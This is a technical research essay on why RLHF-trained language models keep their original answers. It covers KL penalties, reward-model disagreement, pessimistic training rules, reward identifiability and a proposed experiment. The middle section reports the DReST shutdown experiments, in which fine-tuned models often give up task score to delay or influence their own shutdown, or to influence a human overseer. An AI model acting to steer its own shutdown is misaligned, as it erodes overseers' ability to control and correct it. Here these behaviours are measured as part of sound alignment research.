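This is relative pessimism if the baseline is the reference policy, and the lowest-average rule if the baseline is an even split. The latter holds because both reward models give an even split the same average, so subtracting it changes nothing. Petrik and colleagues prove more generally that maximising the worst gain is the same as maximising the worst value if there is no uncertainty about how well the baseline performs.

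A rule can favour the status quo even if it doesn't explicitly refer to it. Jin and colleagues applied the worst-value rule to data from a US job-training study, with the option of letting applicants choose for themselves, as they already did. The rule sent 93.5 per cent of applicants to compulsory training when the researchers assumed no hidden differences between people, but left 98.5 per cent to choose when hidden differences could change the odds of taking part by a factor of up to 1.5. Allowing for these differences made the results of compulsory training or exclusion uncertain, but the data still showed the average result of letting people choose.

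The baseline can also be far from the starting model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, measure gains from one policy and KL divergence from another. In their experiments the baseline is the set of responses that people preferred in the training data. If 95 per cent of those responses were direct answers, the policy in our example would give 95 per cent direct answers for any s between −0.41 and 1.59, with β at 0.1. It would have a flat stretch but no inertia. (Liu and colleagues also weigh how well each reward model fits the data, so their method would not give exactly these numbers.)

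Relative pessimism keeps a policy at its reference less often when there are more than two possible answers. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two alternatives to the baseline and two models of the world. Each alternative gains 1 under a different model and nothing under the other, so neither guarantees a gain, but an even mixture gains one half under both. A language model has a great many answers to mix, and its policy stays at the reference only if no mixture improves every score.

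### The five rules compared

The table gives the probability of the direct answer when q is 5 per cent and β is 0.1. The single reward model scores the two answers equally before sweetening.

| What training maximises, minus the KL penalty | s = −0.5 | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model's score | under 0.1% | 5% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Minimum of raw scores | under 0.1% | 5% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
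| Minimum of scores centred on B | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% | 89% |
| Lowest average score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| Smallest gain over the reference | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 89% |

Without sweetening, three of the rules leave the assistant unchanged, but only one does so because of disagreement. A bonus of 0.5 is enough to identify that rule. A bonus of 1.5 would not distinguish the last three rows, because the doctors' model then determines the worst case under all of them and they produce the same policy.

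### Why one trained policy is not enough

The KL penalty includes the reference policy's log-probabilities, which we can move into the reward. Training then maximises the average of r(y) + β ln π_ref(y), plus β times the entropy of the policy. The second term acts like a bonus added to the reward for each answer. The trained policy depends only on the sum of the reward and this bonus, so we cannot recover the two parts from the policy alone.

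Suppose we find a model that answers directly 5 per cent of the time, and we know only that β was 0.1. The reference policy may also have answered directly 5 per cent of the time, with a reward model that scored both answers equally. Or it may have answered directly 50 per cent of the time, with a reward model that scored the direct answer 0.29 lower, or 95 per cent of the time, with one that scored it 0.59 lower. If we solve the formula for the best policy to find the reward, as Liu and colleagues do, we can find a reward that would produce this model from any reference policy that gives every answer some probability.

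Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer rewards from behaviour, have studied this problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, proves that when agents receive a bonus for entropy, any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for many different rewards, even when the size of the bonus is fixed and known. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all of these rewards. Any two of them differ by some function of the current state, minus the discounted expected value of that function at the next state.

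A chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt has no next situation, so the arbitrary number raises or lowers every answer's score equally. A developer who has the reference policy and knows β can therefore calculate how much higher one answer scores than another. The ambiguity is more serious for an agent that takes many steps, because the arbitrary numbers can change which action appears to earn the higher immediate reward.

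The inferred reward also depends on the penalty the observer assumes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that replacing the entropy term with another suitable function changes the reward recovered from the same behaviour. It also notes that if a policy always takes the best action, an observer can't tell from its behaviour how much better that action is than the alternatives. We lose the same information if we record only a chatbot's most likely answer.

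Observing the optimal policy under more than one set of conditions can resolve some of the ambiguity. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a further result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. Under certain conditions, an observer who sees the optimal policy for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. In fine-tuning, a developer can change β instead of the environment. Suppose the trained log-odds are −12.94 with β at 0.1 and −3.94 with β at 1. If the reward was the same in both runs, the equations L + D/0.1 = −12.94 and L + D/1 = −3.94 give a reward difference D of −1 and reference log-odds L of −2.94.

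The developer now knows from the effective reward that training treated A as one point worse than B, but not how training arrived at that difference. A single reward model may have scored A lower, or two reward models may have disagreed and training took the centred minimum.

A further difficulty is that any policy trained on one reward model with a KL penalty is also the best policy, without the penalty, against an opponent who changes the rewards after seeing the policy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) describe this worst-case problem in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. The opponent can lower some rewards but must raise others in return, within a limit that depends on β and the reference policy.

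Suppose A leads by 0.3 in a single reward model, with β at 0.1 and q at 5 per cent. The penalised policy then answers directly 51 per cent of the time. The opponent's best reply is to subtract 0.233 from A's reward and add 0.067 to B's, which leaves both at 0.067, so the policy gets the same reward whichever answer it gives. From its unsweetened behaviour alone, we could describe this assistant as weighing a set of possible rewards, even though there was only one reward model.

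The two kinds of worst case respond differently when an option is sweetened with a small bonus. If we plot each possible reward as a point, with A's score on one axis and B's on the other, these points form a set, and the slope of its edge at the worst case gives the ratio of the two options' probabilities. Brekelmans and colleagues find that the edge is curved under a KL penalty, so a small bonus moves the worst case to a point with a different slope, which changes the probabilities. For the patients' and doctors' models, the edge is the straight line between two points. The worst case can move along this line without changing the slope, so the probabilities stay equal. A straight stretch of edge is therefore evidence of something a KL penalty on a single reward cannot produce.

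### Penalties as crude pessimism

Other penalties can produce a flat stretch on their own. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities, which for two answers is |p − q|. If a single reward model scores A and B equally before sweetening, and training subtracts this distance with a weight of one, then training maximises ps − |p − q|. Apart from a constant, this is the same objective as relative pessimism with the patients' and doctors' models. The two objectives therefore produce the same policy at every level of sweetening and for every reference policy, even if the same KL penalty is added to both.

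This is a simple case of a result in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020). The paper compares two ways of being cautious when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. An uncertainty-aware method lowers a policy's estimated value more when the data contain less information about its actions. A proximal method lowers it more when the policy is further, in total variation, from the one that collected the data.

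They show that the proximal penalty is a special case of the uncertainty-aware one. They split the uncertainty about a new policy into the uncertainty about the data-collecting policy and an extra part that comes from the actions on which the two differ. When they replace the uncertainty about each action with its largest possible value, the extra part becomes a multiple of the total variation distance between the two policies. A proximal method therefore treats every departure from the data-collecting policy as equally uncertain, including a change to an action that the data cover very well.

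Cheng and colleagues make the same connection from the other direction. In the extreme case where their method does little more than imitate the behaviour policy, the worst-case gain measures distance from that policy. In both cases, the penalty and the pessimism are the same when the training method does not use evidence about particular actions.

Buckman and colleagues predicted that, as the dataset grew, uncertainty-aware methods would approach the best policy but proximal methods would not, because the proximal penalty remains even when the data describe the environment perfectly. Their experiments in a small simulated grid, with datasets of one to 200,000 recorded steps, matched this prediction. They also tested neural networks on simple video games. In one, Freeway, the pessimistic method hardly improved on copying the recorded behaviour, though a method with no pessimism came close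 to the best possible score on some of the same datasets.

Collecting more ratings would not distinguish a penalty from a real disagreement between patients and doctors. More ratings should bring the reward models closer together and narrow the flat stretch if the models differ because each learned from too few. But if patients and doctors want different answers, more ratings will only measure the difference more accurately, and the flat stretch will remain, as it would under a total variation penalty.

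The developer can instead change the ensemble. Removing the doctors' model ends the flat stretch if disagreement caused it, since the patients' model scores A higher whenever s is above −1. A total variation penalty would still keep the policy unchanged until A's lead exceeded the penalty coefficient. Someone who can only observe the trained model's choices cannot run an equivalent test, however many bonuses they try. The result of Buckman and colleagues does not apply in this exact form to the usual KL penalty, which is smooth at the reference policy and so has no flat stretch.

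### When beta controls both causes

Varying β separates the reference policy from the reward only if the reward stays the same. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* describes a method in which it does not. An imagined adversary puts more weight on the reward models that give a response low scores, and pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the original ones. For an ensemble of k equally weighted models, the response's effective reward is

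−β ln( (1/k) Σ exp(−r_i/β) ).

If β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the weights, and the effective reward is the mean score. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the effective reward becomes the minimum. Mean and worst-case optimisation are therefore the formula's two limits. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which penalises variance, approximates the formula.

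On the raw scores in our example, A's effective lead is s for every β, because the two reward models differ by one point on each answer. If we centre the scores on B first, which is not part of the paper's method, A's effective lead becomes s − β ln cosh(1/β), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The table shows the results when q is 5 per cent.

| β | Doctors' share of the adversary's weight | A's effective lead without sweetening | Bonus needed for an even split |
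|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.93 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 88% | −0.43 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 55% | −0.05 | 29.5 |

Increasing β strengthens the pull of the reference policy and reduces the effect of the doctors' model. A developer who trained at β = 1 and β = 10 and drew a straight line through the two bonuses would get an intercept of 0.48 and conclude that the doctors' model scored A about half a point lower, when it actually scored A a full point lower.

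The variance approximation makes this worse. The paper recommends it for small ensembles, with a coefficient of 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the paper's variance formula would put A 10 points behind, although no reward model puts it more than one point behind. The paper warns that the approximation can fall below the lowest score in the ensemble when β is small.

*A Unifying Lens* uses the same coefficient for the penalties on the policy and the adversary for simplicity, but notes that they have different purposes and need not be equal. If the developer fixes the adversary's coefficient at 0.1 and varies only the policy's coefficient, β, the bonus needed for an even split is 0.93 − βL. This is again linear in β, with the effect of the disagreement as the intercept and the reference policy's log-odds determining the slope.

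## What have experiments on language models measured so far?

In the worked example, we could change beta, the bonus or the ensemble one at a time and calculate the effect on the policy. Researchers who study preference gaps in real language models have mostly tested only whether a model's choices fit a complete ranking. One group trained models to lack a preference, while others looked for missing or inconsistent preferences in released models.

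### A reward for choosing at random

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). A trajectory is one run from start to shutdown. The reward is meant to make an agent choose at random between a short run and a long one, but do its task as well as possible on whichever it chooses.

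The agent faces the same choice many times, with no way to tell one round from another. In round i its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is its score on the task, m is the highest score possible at the run length it chose, k is the number of lengths on offer, a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent is writing a report that can score up to 5 on a short run and up to 9 on a long one. The fraction c/m is 1 for the best report at either length, so the long run has no advantage. A long-run report that scores 7 gets 0.78, so better reports still earn more. The other factor penalises repetition. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row, the best report earns 0.59 on an eleventh long run and 1.69 on a short one. If the ten rounds had been evenly split, the best report would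 earn 1 at either length.

The agent cannot alternate because every round looks the same to it, so it does best by choosing between the two lengths at random with equal probability. Over 32 rounds with λ at 0.9, a policy that always takes the long run earns about 16 in total, while one that tosses a fair coin earns about 33 on average.

Cullen and colleagues used this reward to train neural networks that collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button delays shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward for coins always settled on one run length, so the entropy of their choice was zero. DReST agents had an entropy of 0.75 with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another. The first algorithm included a small bonus for randomness, which works like a KL penalty toward an evenly split reference policy. But the bonus cannot explain the result, since the ordinary agents were trained with a bonus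 nearly as large and the second algorithm didn't use one.

### Four language models

The researchers' main results on language models come from a version of their paper corrected on 7 October 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b on 2,048 prompts. A typical prompt asks the model to analyse a dataset for an economist and gives the score the analysis would get after an early or a late shutdown. The model then chooses when to be shut down and, in most prompts, whether to deliver the better or the worse analysis.

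The researchers trained each model five times with DReST and five times with a default reward of 0.1 times the task score, using different random seeds but otherwise identical setups. They also tested the models without this fine-tuning. The test had 500 prompts about tasks that did not appear in training, and the researchers sampled eight answers to each. They call the entropy of the choice between run lengths "neutrality", and the table gives its average over the test prompts.

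| Model | Before fine-tuning | Default reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Measuring randomness from eight answers slightly understates it. A fair coin would average about 0.90, so gpt-oss-20b is close to the maximum. The DReST models also achieved at least 99 per cent of the score available at the run length they chose, so the quality of their work stayed high.

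### Ruling out option order

In an earlier version of their paper, Cullen and colleagues reported neutrality of almost exactly 1 for two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their language-model results. If the short run is option (a) in half the prompts, a model that always picks (a) will look evenly split even though its choices are not random. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments with larger models, randomised the order, and had the models reason briefly before answering.

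They also checked the new results for the same problem. They calculated neutrality from four answers to a prompt with the options in one order, and again from four answers split evenly between two orders. A model that chose by position alone would score 0 on the same-order estimate and could score as high as 1 on the split estimate. The DReST models' same-order estimates ranged from 0.36 to 0.78, compared with at most 0.07 for default models, and were at most 0.06 lower than their split estimates. Four flips of a fair coin would score 0.78 on average, so some of these models were about as random as the test could detect. Option order therefore explains very little of the randomness in the corrected results.

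### Paying to change the odds of shutdown

The researchers then tested whether the models would give something up to influence when they were shut down. In one prompt, the model is summarising a legal case. There is a 65 per cent chance that it will be shut down early and the summary will score 3, and a 35 per cent chance that it will be shut down late and the summary will score 9. The model can spend time on a script that reduces the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the lost time lowers the scores to 1 and 7.

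The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but it makes the summary two points worse whenever shutdown happens. Thornley's argument implies that a competent agent with no preference between run lengths will not use the script. The training prompts contained no gambles like this, so the test measures whether the trained behaviour extends to a new kind of choice.

The researchers added a second test after they noticed that DReST had the largest effect where the action gained little. In the second test's 300 prompts, the action raises the expected score by 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table shows how often each model gave something up to influence shutdown.

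| Model | Main test: before fine-tuning | Main test: default | Main test: DReST | Low-gain test: before fine-tuning | Low-gain test: default | Low-gain test: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 62.1% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

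DReST made every model pay less often, but on the main test all four still paid in about two-thirds of their answers or more. A fully neutral model would never pay, however large the gain. The models paid less often when the gain was small, so they probably still give some weight to the expected score.

The most obvious rival explanation for the drop is that a reward that trains a model to randomise in one setting might make it more random everywhere, which would lower any rate above 50 per cent. An earlier result was open to the same objection. In April, Cullen and colleagues reported that default versions of Llama-3.2-3B chose to influence a human overseer 91 per cent of the time and DReST versions 47 per cent. A model that chose at random would have done about the same as the DReST versions.

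The low-gain test answers the noise objection for Qwen3-14B, whose rate fell below 50 per cent, because noise can move a rate toward 50 per cent but not past it. Granite's 48.3 per cent is less convincing because its five training runs varied by about seven points around that average. The other two models stayed well above 50 per cent, so the case against noise for them depends on the control tests, which offered similar actions with different consequences.

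| What the action does | Default models that take it | DReST models that take it | What the DReST result tells against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the score at one or both run lengths | 99–100% | 95–100% | A habit of leaving shutdown alone |
| Lowers both the expected score and the score at each length | 2–6% | 3–8% | General noise |
| Costs points and makes early shutdown more likely | 0.1–1.4% | 0.1–2.4% | A new liking for early shutdown |
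| Makes early shutdown more likely and improves the score at each length | 99–100% | 92–98% | A refusal to bring shutdown forward |

Noise fits these figures poorly. To lower Qwen's rate on the main test from 80.5 to 67.7 per cent, coin tosses would have to replace about 42 per cent of its choices. The same noise would lower its rate on the first control from 98.9 to 78 per cent, but the DReST versions took the action 97.5 per cent of the time on that control. Noise that shrinks all the log-odds by the same factor fits better, but it still predicts only 91 per cent.

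The researchers also made the original Qwen model more random by raising its sampling temperature, which makes it more likely to choose unlikely words. At a temperature of 1.6, its rates of influencing shutdown changed by at most about two percentage points. At 2.0, 37 per cent of its answers were unreadable. Ordinary sampling noise therefore doesn't reproduce the effect of DReST. However, no temperature they tried made the model as random as DReST did, so they could not compare two equally random models.

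The first control also tests for inertia. Doing nothing is the status quo in these prompts, so a model that had only learned to do nothing would have passed the main test but failed this control. In the control, the DReST models nearly always acted.

### Neither a penalty nor a committee

A KL penalty toward the starting model cannot explain why these models choose at random. Cullen and colleagues used no such penalty in their April runs, and neutrality still reached 0.97. The four models in the October version had neutrality between 0.03 and 0.23 before training, so a penalty with any coefficient would have pulled it back toward those low values.

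Even without a penalty, a model can be slow to learn a choice it rarely makes. With λ at 0.9, if one of the 32 answers sampled for a prompt is a short run and the rest are long, the short run would earn about 2.5 and the long ones about 0.5 each. But the model can't learn from that bonus if no short run is sampled.

The shutdown tests also show signs of inherited habits. Gemma and gpt-oss-20b paid most often both before and after fine-tuning, while Qwen and Granite paid least often both times. This could be inertia, or the models may differ in how readily they apply what they learned to a new kind of prompt. Further training could distinguish these explanations by showing whether the rates keep falling.

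Disagreement between reward models did not contribute to the result, because a single formula scored every answer. DReST rewards randomisation directly, so it can produce the behaviour of an agent with a preference gap even without a committee of reward models and with little pull toward the starting model. A developer who received one of these models without its training record might look for disagreement between raters when there was none.

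The trained behaviour looks more like a preference gap than indifference. The models nearly always choose the better of two long runs, but they choose randomly between a short run and a long one. The best long run outscores the best short run by three points in one published prompt and by four in another, yet the reward favours an even split in both. An indifferent agent would respond to the extra point by favouring the long run. However, neutrality is an average over prompts, so it doesn't measure how the split changes as the long run's lead grows. A proper sweetening test would change one score in an otherwise identical prompt.

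The reward also combines two changes whose effects the experiment does not separate. Dividing by the highest available score makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding, which by itself would train the model to be indifferent between them. The penalty for repetition pushes the choice toward an even split. The default reward has neither. Some of the fall in payments to influence shutdown could therefore come from the division alone. Training with the division but without the repetition penalty would show how much.

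### Choices that no single ranking fits

Other researchers have looked for incomplete or conflicting preferences that nobody deliberately put into the models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs. Two tasks had correct answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two were to choose the funnier of two jokes and to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit.

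The models had to choose one item from every pair. Chawla and colleagues repeated each comparison with four wordings and in both orders, and labeled the items with random letters, so that a bias toward one position or letter would not be mistaken for a preference between the items.

They wanted to know whether a single ranking plus noise could explain the answers. Suppose every item has a fixed score, and a model adds a fresh random error to each score before it picks the higher one. The errors will sometimes reverse a choice, but the percentages must still follow a pattern. If A beats B in 70 per cent of comparisons and B beats C in 60 per cent, then A must beat C in at least 70 per cent. In symbols, with p_ij as the probability of choosing i over j,

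p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk) whenever p_ij and p_jk are both at least 1/2.

The researchers measured how far the models' answers fell short of this rule and compared the shortfall with what a single noisy ranking would produce by chance. They rejected a single ranking as the explanation for nearly all combinations of model and task. Among answers to one wording in one order, the inconsistencies remained statistically significant for every combination. In one example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

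Chawla and colleagues propose that each language model draws on several internally consistent rankings, one of which decides any given answer. They fitted a statistical model based on this idea that also allows for some random answers. It often explained the inconsistencies better than a single ranking did. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight. An asterisk marks a fit that the researchers flag as unreliable.

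| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |

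People's answers to the runaway car question gave 2.57, so several of the models look about as divided as a human population. But in the researchers' tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well and did worse with five, so the highest figures in the table are less certain.

The factual tasks weaken the idea that several rankings reflect several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B has an effective count of 4.86 for city populations, twice its count for choosing whom to sacrifice. The model may know some populations and guess others from the city's fame or state. Switching between ways of guessing could produce several rankings without conflicting values.

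Chawla and colleagues' test rules out one kind of noise, in which a model has a single ranking and makes an independent error in each choice. But they note that correlated errors, or comparisons along several dimensions, can also produce cycles. The experiment also cannot directly identify indifference or a preference gap, because the models had to pick one item each time and the experiment did not test whether slightly improving an option changed their choice.

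Sweetening would help distinguish several firm rankings from one noisy ranking. Suppose that three-quarters of the time the painkiller assistant follows a ranking with the pharmacist referral far ahead, and otherwise follows one with the direct answer far ahead. It then answers directly 25 per cent of the time, and a small bonus for the direct answer changes nothing because it reverses neither ranking. With a single noisy ranking, the same bonus would immediately raise that 25 per cent. A mixture of rankings can therefore keep the rate flat over a range of small bonuses, even though neither ranking has a veto over the other.

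It is also unknown where the rankings come from. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb conflicting views both from pretraining text written by millions of people and from the many people who rate answers in later training. The rankings may come mainly from pretraining, in which case fine-tuning only failed to remove them, or disagreement between raters may have helped to create them. Running the same comparisons on a model before and after fine-tuning would help to separate these explanations, but this experiment tested each model at only one stage.

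### Letting a model decline to choose

Forcing a language model to choose hides any lack of preference, as it does in experiments on people. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) therefore let 24 models also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where these values conflicted.

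When the models compared values in the abstract, they gave one of the two neutral responses, "Depends" or "Equal Preference", in 48.2 to 100 per cent of cases. This rate is different from the entropy measure that Cullen and colleagues call neutrality. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70 per cent of the time. In the dilemmas, versions of Mistral-3-8B almost always gave a neutral response, whereas Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly chose one of the two actions.

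Allowing neutral responses also changed how well the values a model endorsed matched its choices in the dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the rank correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral responses to the comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas. This suggests that many of the forced answers about abstract values were weak or arbitrary, and that leaving them out produced a better ranking. When models could give neutral responses in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few definite choices remained to rank the values reliably.

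The two neutral responses do not reliably distinguish indifference from a preference gap. A model that answers "Depends" may have a definite preference in every situation and lack only a general rule. "Equal Preference" may be a polite way to avoid an argument. Unlike Cettolin and Riedl, who studied people, Mahajan and colleagues did not vary the options in small steps, so a model with a preference gap and an indifferent one could give the same responses.

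The experiment also used deterministic decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely next word. This prevents random sampling from changing the answers, but the experiment therefore cannot measure stochastic choice. A model that slightly favours "Depends" and one that is certain of it would both give that response. Reward-model disagreement could make a model neutral in this sense, but so could a cautious tone that raters liked or that the model already had before fine-tuning.

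Mahajan and colleagues tested whether instructions could change the models' choices by putting each model's own ranking of the values into its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, and giving it the dilemmas again. A few models then followed their stated ranking more closely, but many followed it less closely, including all those in the Claude family. The researchers suggest that a list of values in the prompt is often too weak to override a model's existing tendencies. They changed only the prompt, not the training, so we can't tell from this result whether those tendencies came from pretraining, the reward models or a penalty that preserved the starting policy.

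## What experiment would identify the cause in a given model?

To find out why a fine-tuned model kept its original answer, a researcher has to change the training as well as the prompt and see whether the answer changes. No published study appears to have varied the KL penalty, the reference policy and the disagreement between reward models in one experiment, so the design below is a proposal. Coste and colleagues came closest by testing their rules for combining scores at several KL coefficients, but they measured the quality of the responses, not which of two answers a policy gave. They also did not know beforehand where their reward models would disagree. Cullen and colleagues trained language models to lack a preference, but they used one reward formula and no committee of reward models.

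### Planting the disagreement

A developer can ensure that the two models disagree by writing the scores instead of learning them. For the earlier question about alcohol and antibiotics, a program checks whether each response answers directly or refers the user to a pharmacist, then looks up two scores. The patients' model gives the direct answer 1 and the referral 0, and the doctors' model does the reverse. Both give any other response a low score.

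The experiment needs a training rule that can produce a flat stretch, such as relative pessimism applied to each prompt separately. Taking the minimum of raw scores can't produce one. For each prompt, training samples a batch of responses, estimates how much each reward model's average score has risen above its average for a frozen baseline policy, and follows the gradient of the smaller gain. With the disagreeing pair, the policy will fluctuate around the baseline, so the developer should average over several late checkpoints.

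| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| KL coefficient, beta | 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 |
| Reference policy | Answers directly 5% or 95% of the time |
| Ensemble | Patients' and doctors' models; two copies of the patients' model; two copies of the doctors' model; the average of the two models |
| Bonus | None, or 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.5 for either answer |

Two copies of the patients' model go through the same training rule as the disagreeing pair, but they always give the same scores. Averaging keeps both sets of scores but removes each model's veto. The experiment also includes copies of the doctors' model because an assistant that keeps referring people may simply have learned that referrals score higher.

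The developer can make both reference policies by briefly fine-tuning one base model on example answers in the two proportions. The bonuses of 0.9 and 1.1 fall just inside and just outside the planted gap, which ends at 1. During training, the developer must add the bonus to the scores for each answer in turn. Testing in only one direction is weak evidence, because a small bonus for the direct answer would also fail to change a policy with a strong preference for referrals.

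The full design has 416 combinations, which require 2,080 training runs at five random seeds per combination. A smaller version needs 160 runs because it tests every bonus size in each run, giving different bonuses to different groups of questions. Since a network shares its weights between questions, a large bonus on one group could affect the others, so the developer should repeat a few of the bonuses in separate runs.

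GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, and the developer has to switch this step off for the experiment to work. With only two answers, the step gives a lead of 0.1 the same weight as a lead of 1, so every bonus on the ladder would have the same effect on training.

### What each cause predicts

The next table gives the predicted share of direct answers when the reference policy answers directly 5 per cent of the time. The first four rows assume that training has found the best policy. The last row uses the learning equation from Sinha and colleagues and stops every run at the step where the unsweetened policy reaches 12.5 per cent direct answers.

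| Cause | Ensemble and beta | Referral +0.5 | No bonus | Direct +0.5 | Direct +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia from the penalty | Copies of patients' model, 1 | 8% | 12.5% | 19% | 39% |
| Disagreement | Patients and doctors, 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | near 100% |
| Both | Patients and doctors, 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Indifference | Average, 1 | 3% | 5% | 8% | 19% |
| Unfinished training | Copies of patients' model, 0 | 7% | 12.5% | 30% | 87% |

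Only the two rows with disagreement are flat between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range they differ, because a policy with no penalty switches completely while a penalised one shifts gradually. The inertia and unfinished rows both start at 12.5 per cent, so someone who tried only one or two small bonuses could easily confuse them.

Further changes to the training separate the causes more clearly.

| Cause | Reference swapped to 95%, no bonus | Members averaged, direct +0.5 | Penalty lifted, no bonus | Ten times the training, no bonus |
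|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia from the penalty | 98% | 19% | near 100% | 12.5% |
| Disagreement | 95% | near 100% | no penalty to lift | 5% |
| Both | 95% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Indifference | 95% | 8% | no fixed direction | 5% |
| Unfinished training | 97% | 30% | no penalty to lift | 99% |

**Swapping the reference with the rewards fixed** changes the usual answer in every row, so it cannot identify the cause. The change does rule out an ordinary preference, because if both reward models scored the referral 1 point higher and beta were 0.1, the assistant would refer nearly everyone with either reference.

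The swap is more useful if the developer separates the reference policy's roles. In ordinary fine-tuning, the same model supplies the starting weights, the reference for the KL penalty, and the baseline for relative pessimism. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the developer swaps only the model in the KL penalty. With the members averaged, the assistant should follow the new reference and answer directly 95 per cent of the time. With the disagreeing pair, it should stay at the baseline's 5 per cent, because a penalty this weak cannot outweigh the doctors' veto. At a beta of 1, the penalty could outweigh the veto, and the assistant would answer directly 87.5 per cent of the time.

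Changing only the starting weights tests whether training is unfinished. Two runs with the same rewards, penalty and baseline should converge to the same policy, and if they don't, at least one hasn't finished training. The exception is when the two answers earn equal reward and there is no penalty, because every mixture of them is then equally good.

Averaging the members removes their disagreement while keeping the penalty fixed. This ends the flat stretch wherever disagreement caused it, but with beta at 1 the change is only from 5 to 8 per cent. A developer who expected the assistant to start answering directly would wrongly conclude that disagreement had played no part. If the assistant now responds to small bonuses at all, that is a sign that disagreement did play a part.

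One experiment is to take the finished policy, set beta to zero and continue training. An assistant that only the penalty held back should move to the higher-scoring answer, while one under a veto should stay at the baseline. Indifference is harder to recognise, because a policy can settle on one answer even when reward doesn't favour it. Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising average reward pushes a policy toward a single outcome, and that a KL penalty merely opposes this. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that even with the penalty on, the target policy itself tends to concentrate its probability when regularisation is weak and rewards are equal.

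*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that entropy fell in small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models trained on random rewards with the usual symmetric clipping. An assistant could therefore stop mixing its answers after the penalty is removed without having acquired a preference. The experiment needs a control run with random rewards, and the developer should also check whether policies from both references move toward the same answer. They will if the cause is inertia, but if it is indifference, each is more likely to settle on the answer it already gave most often.

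### How long to train

A small bonus also gives a policy little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks every response correctly. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in those scores. Tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

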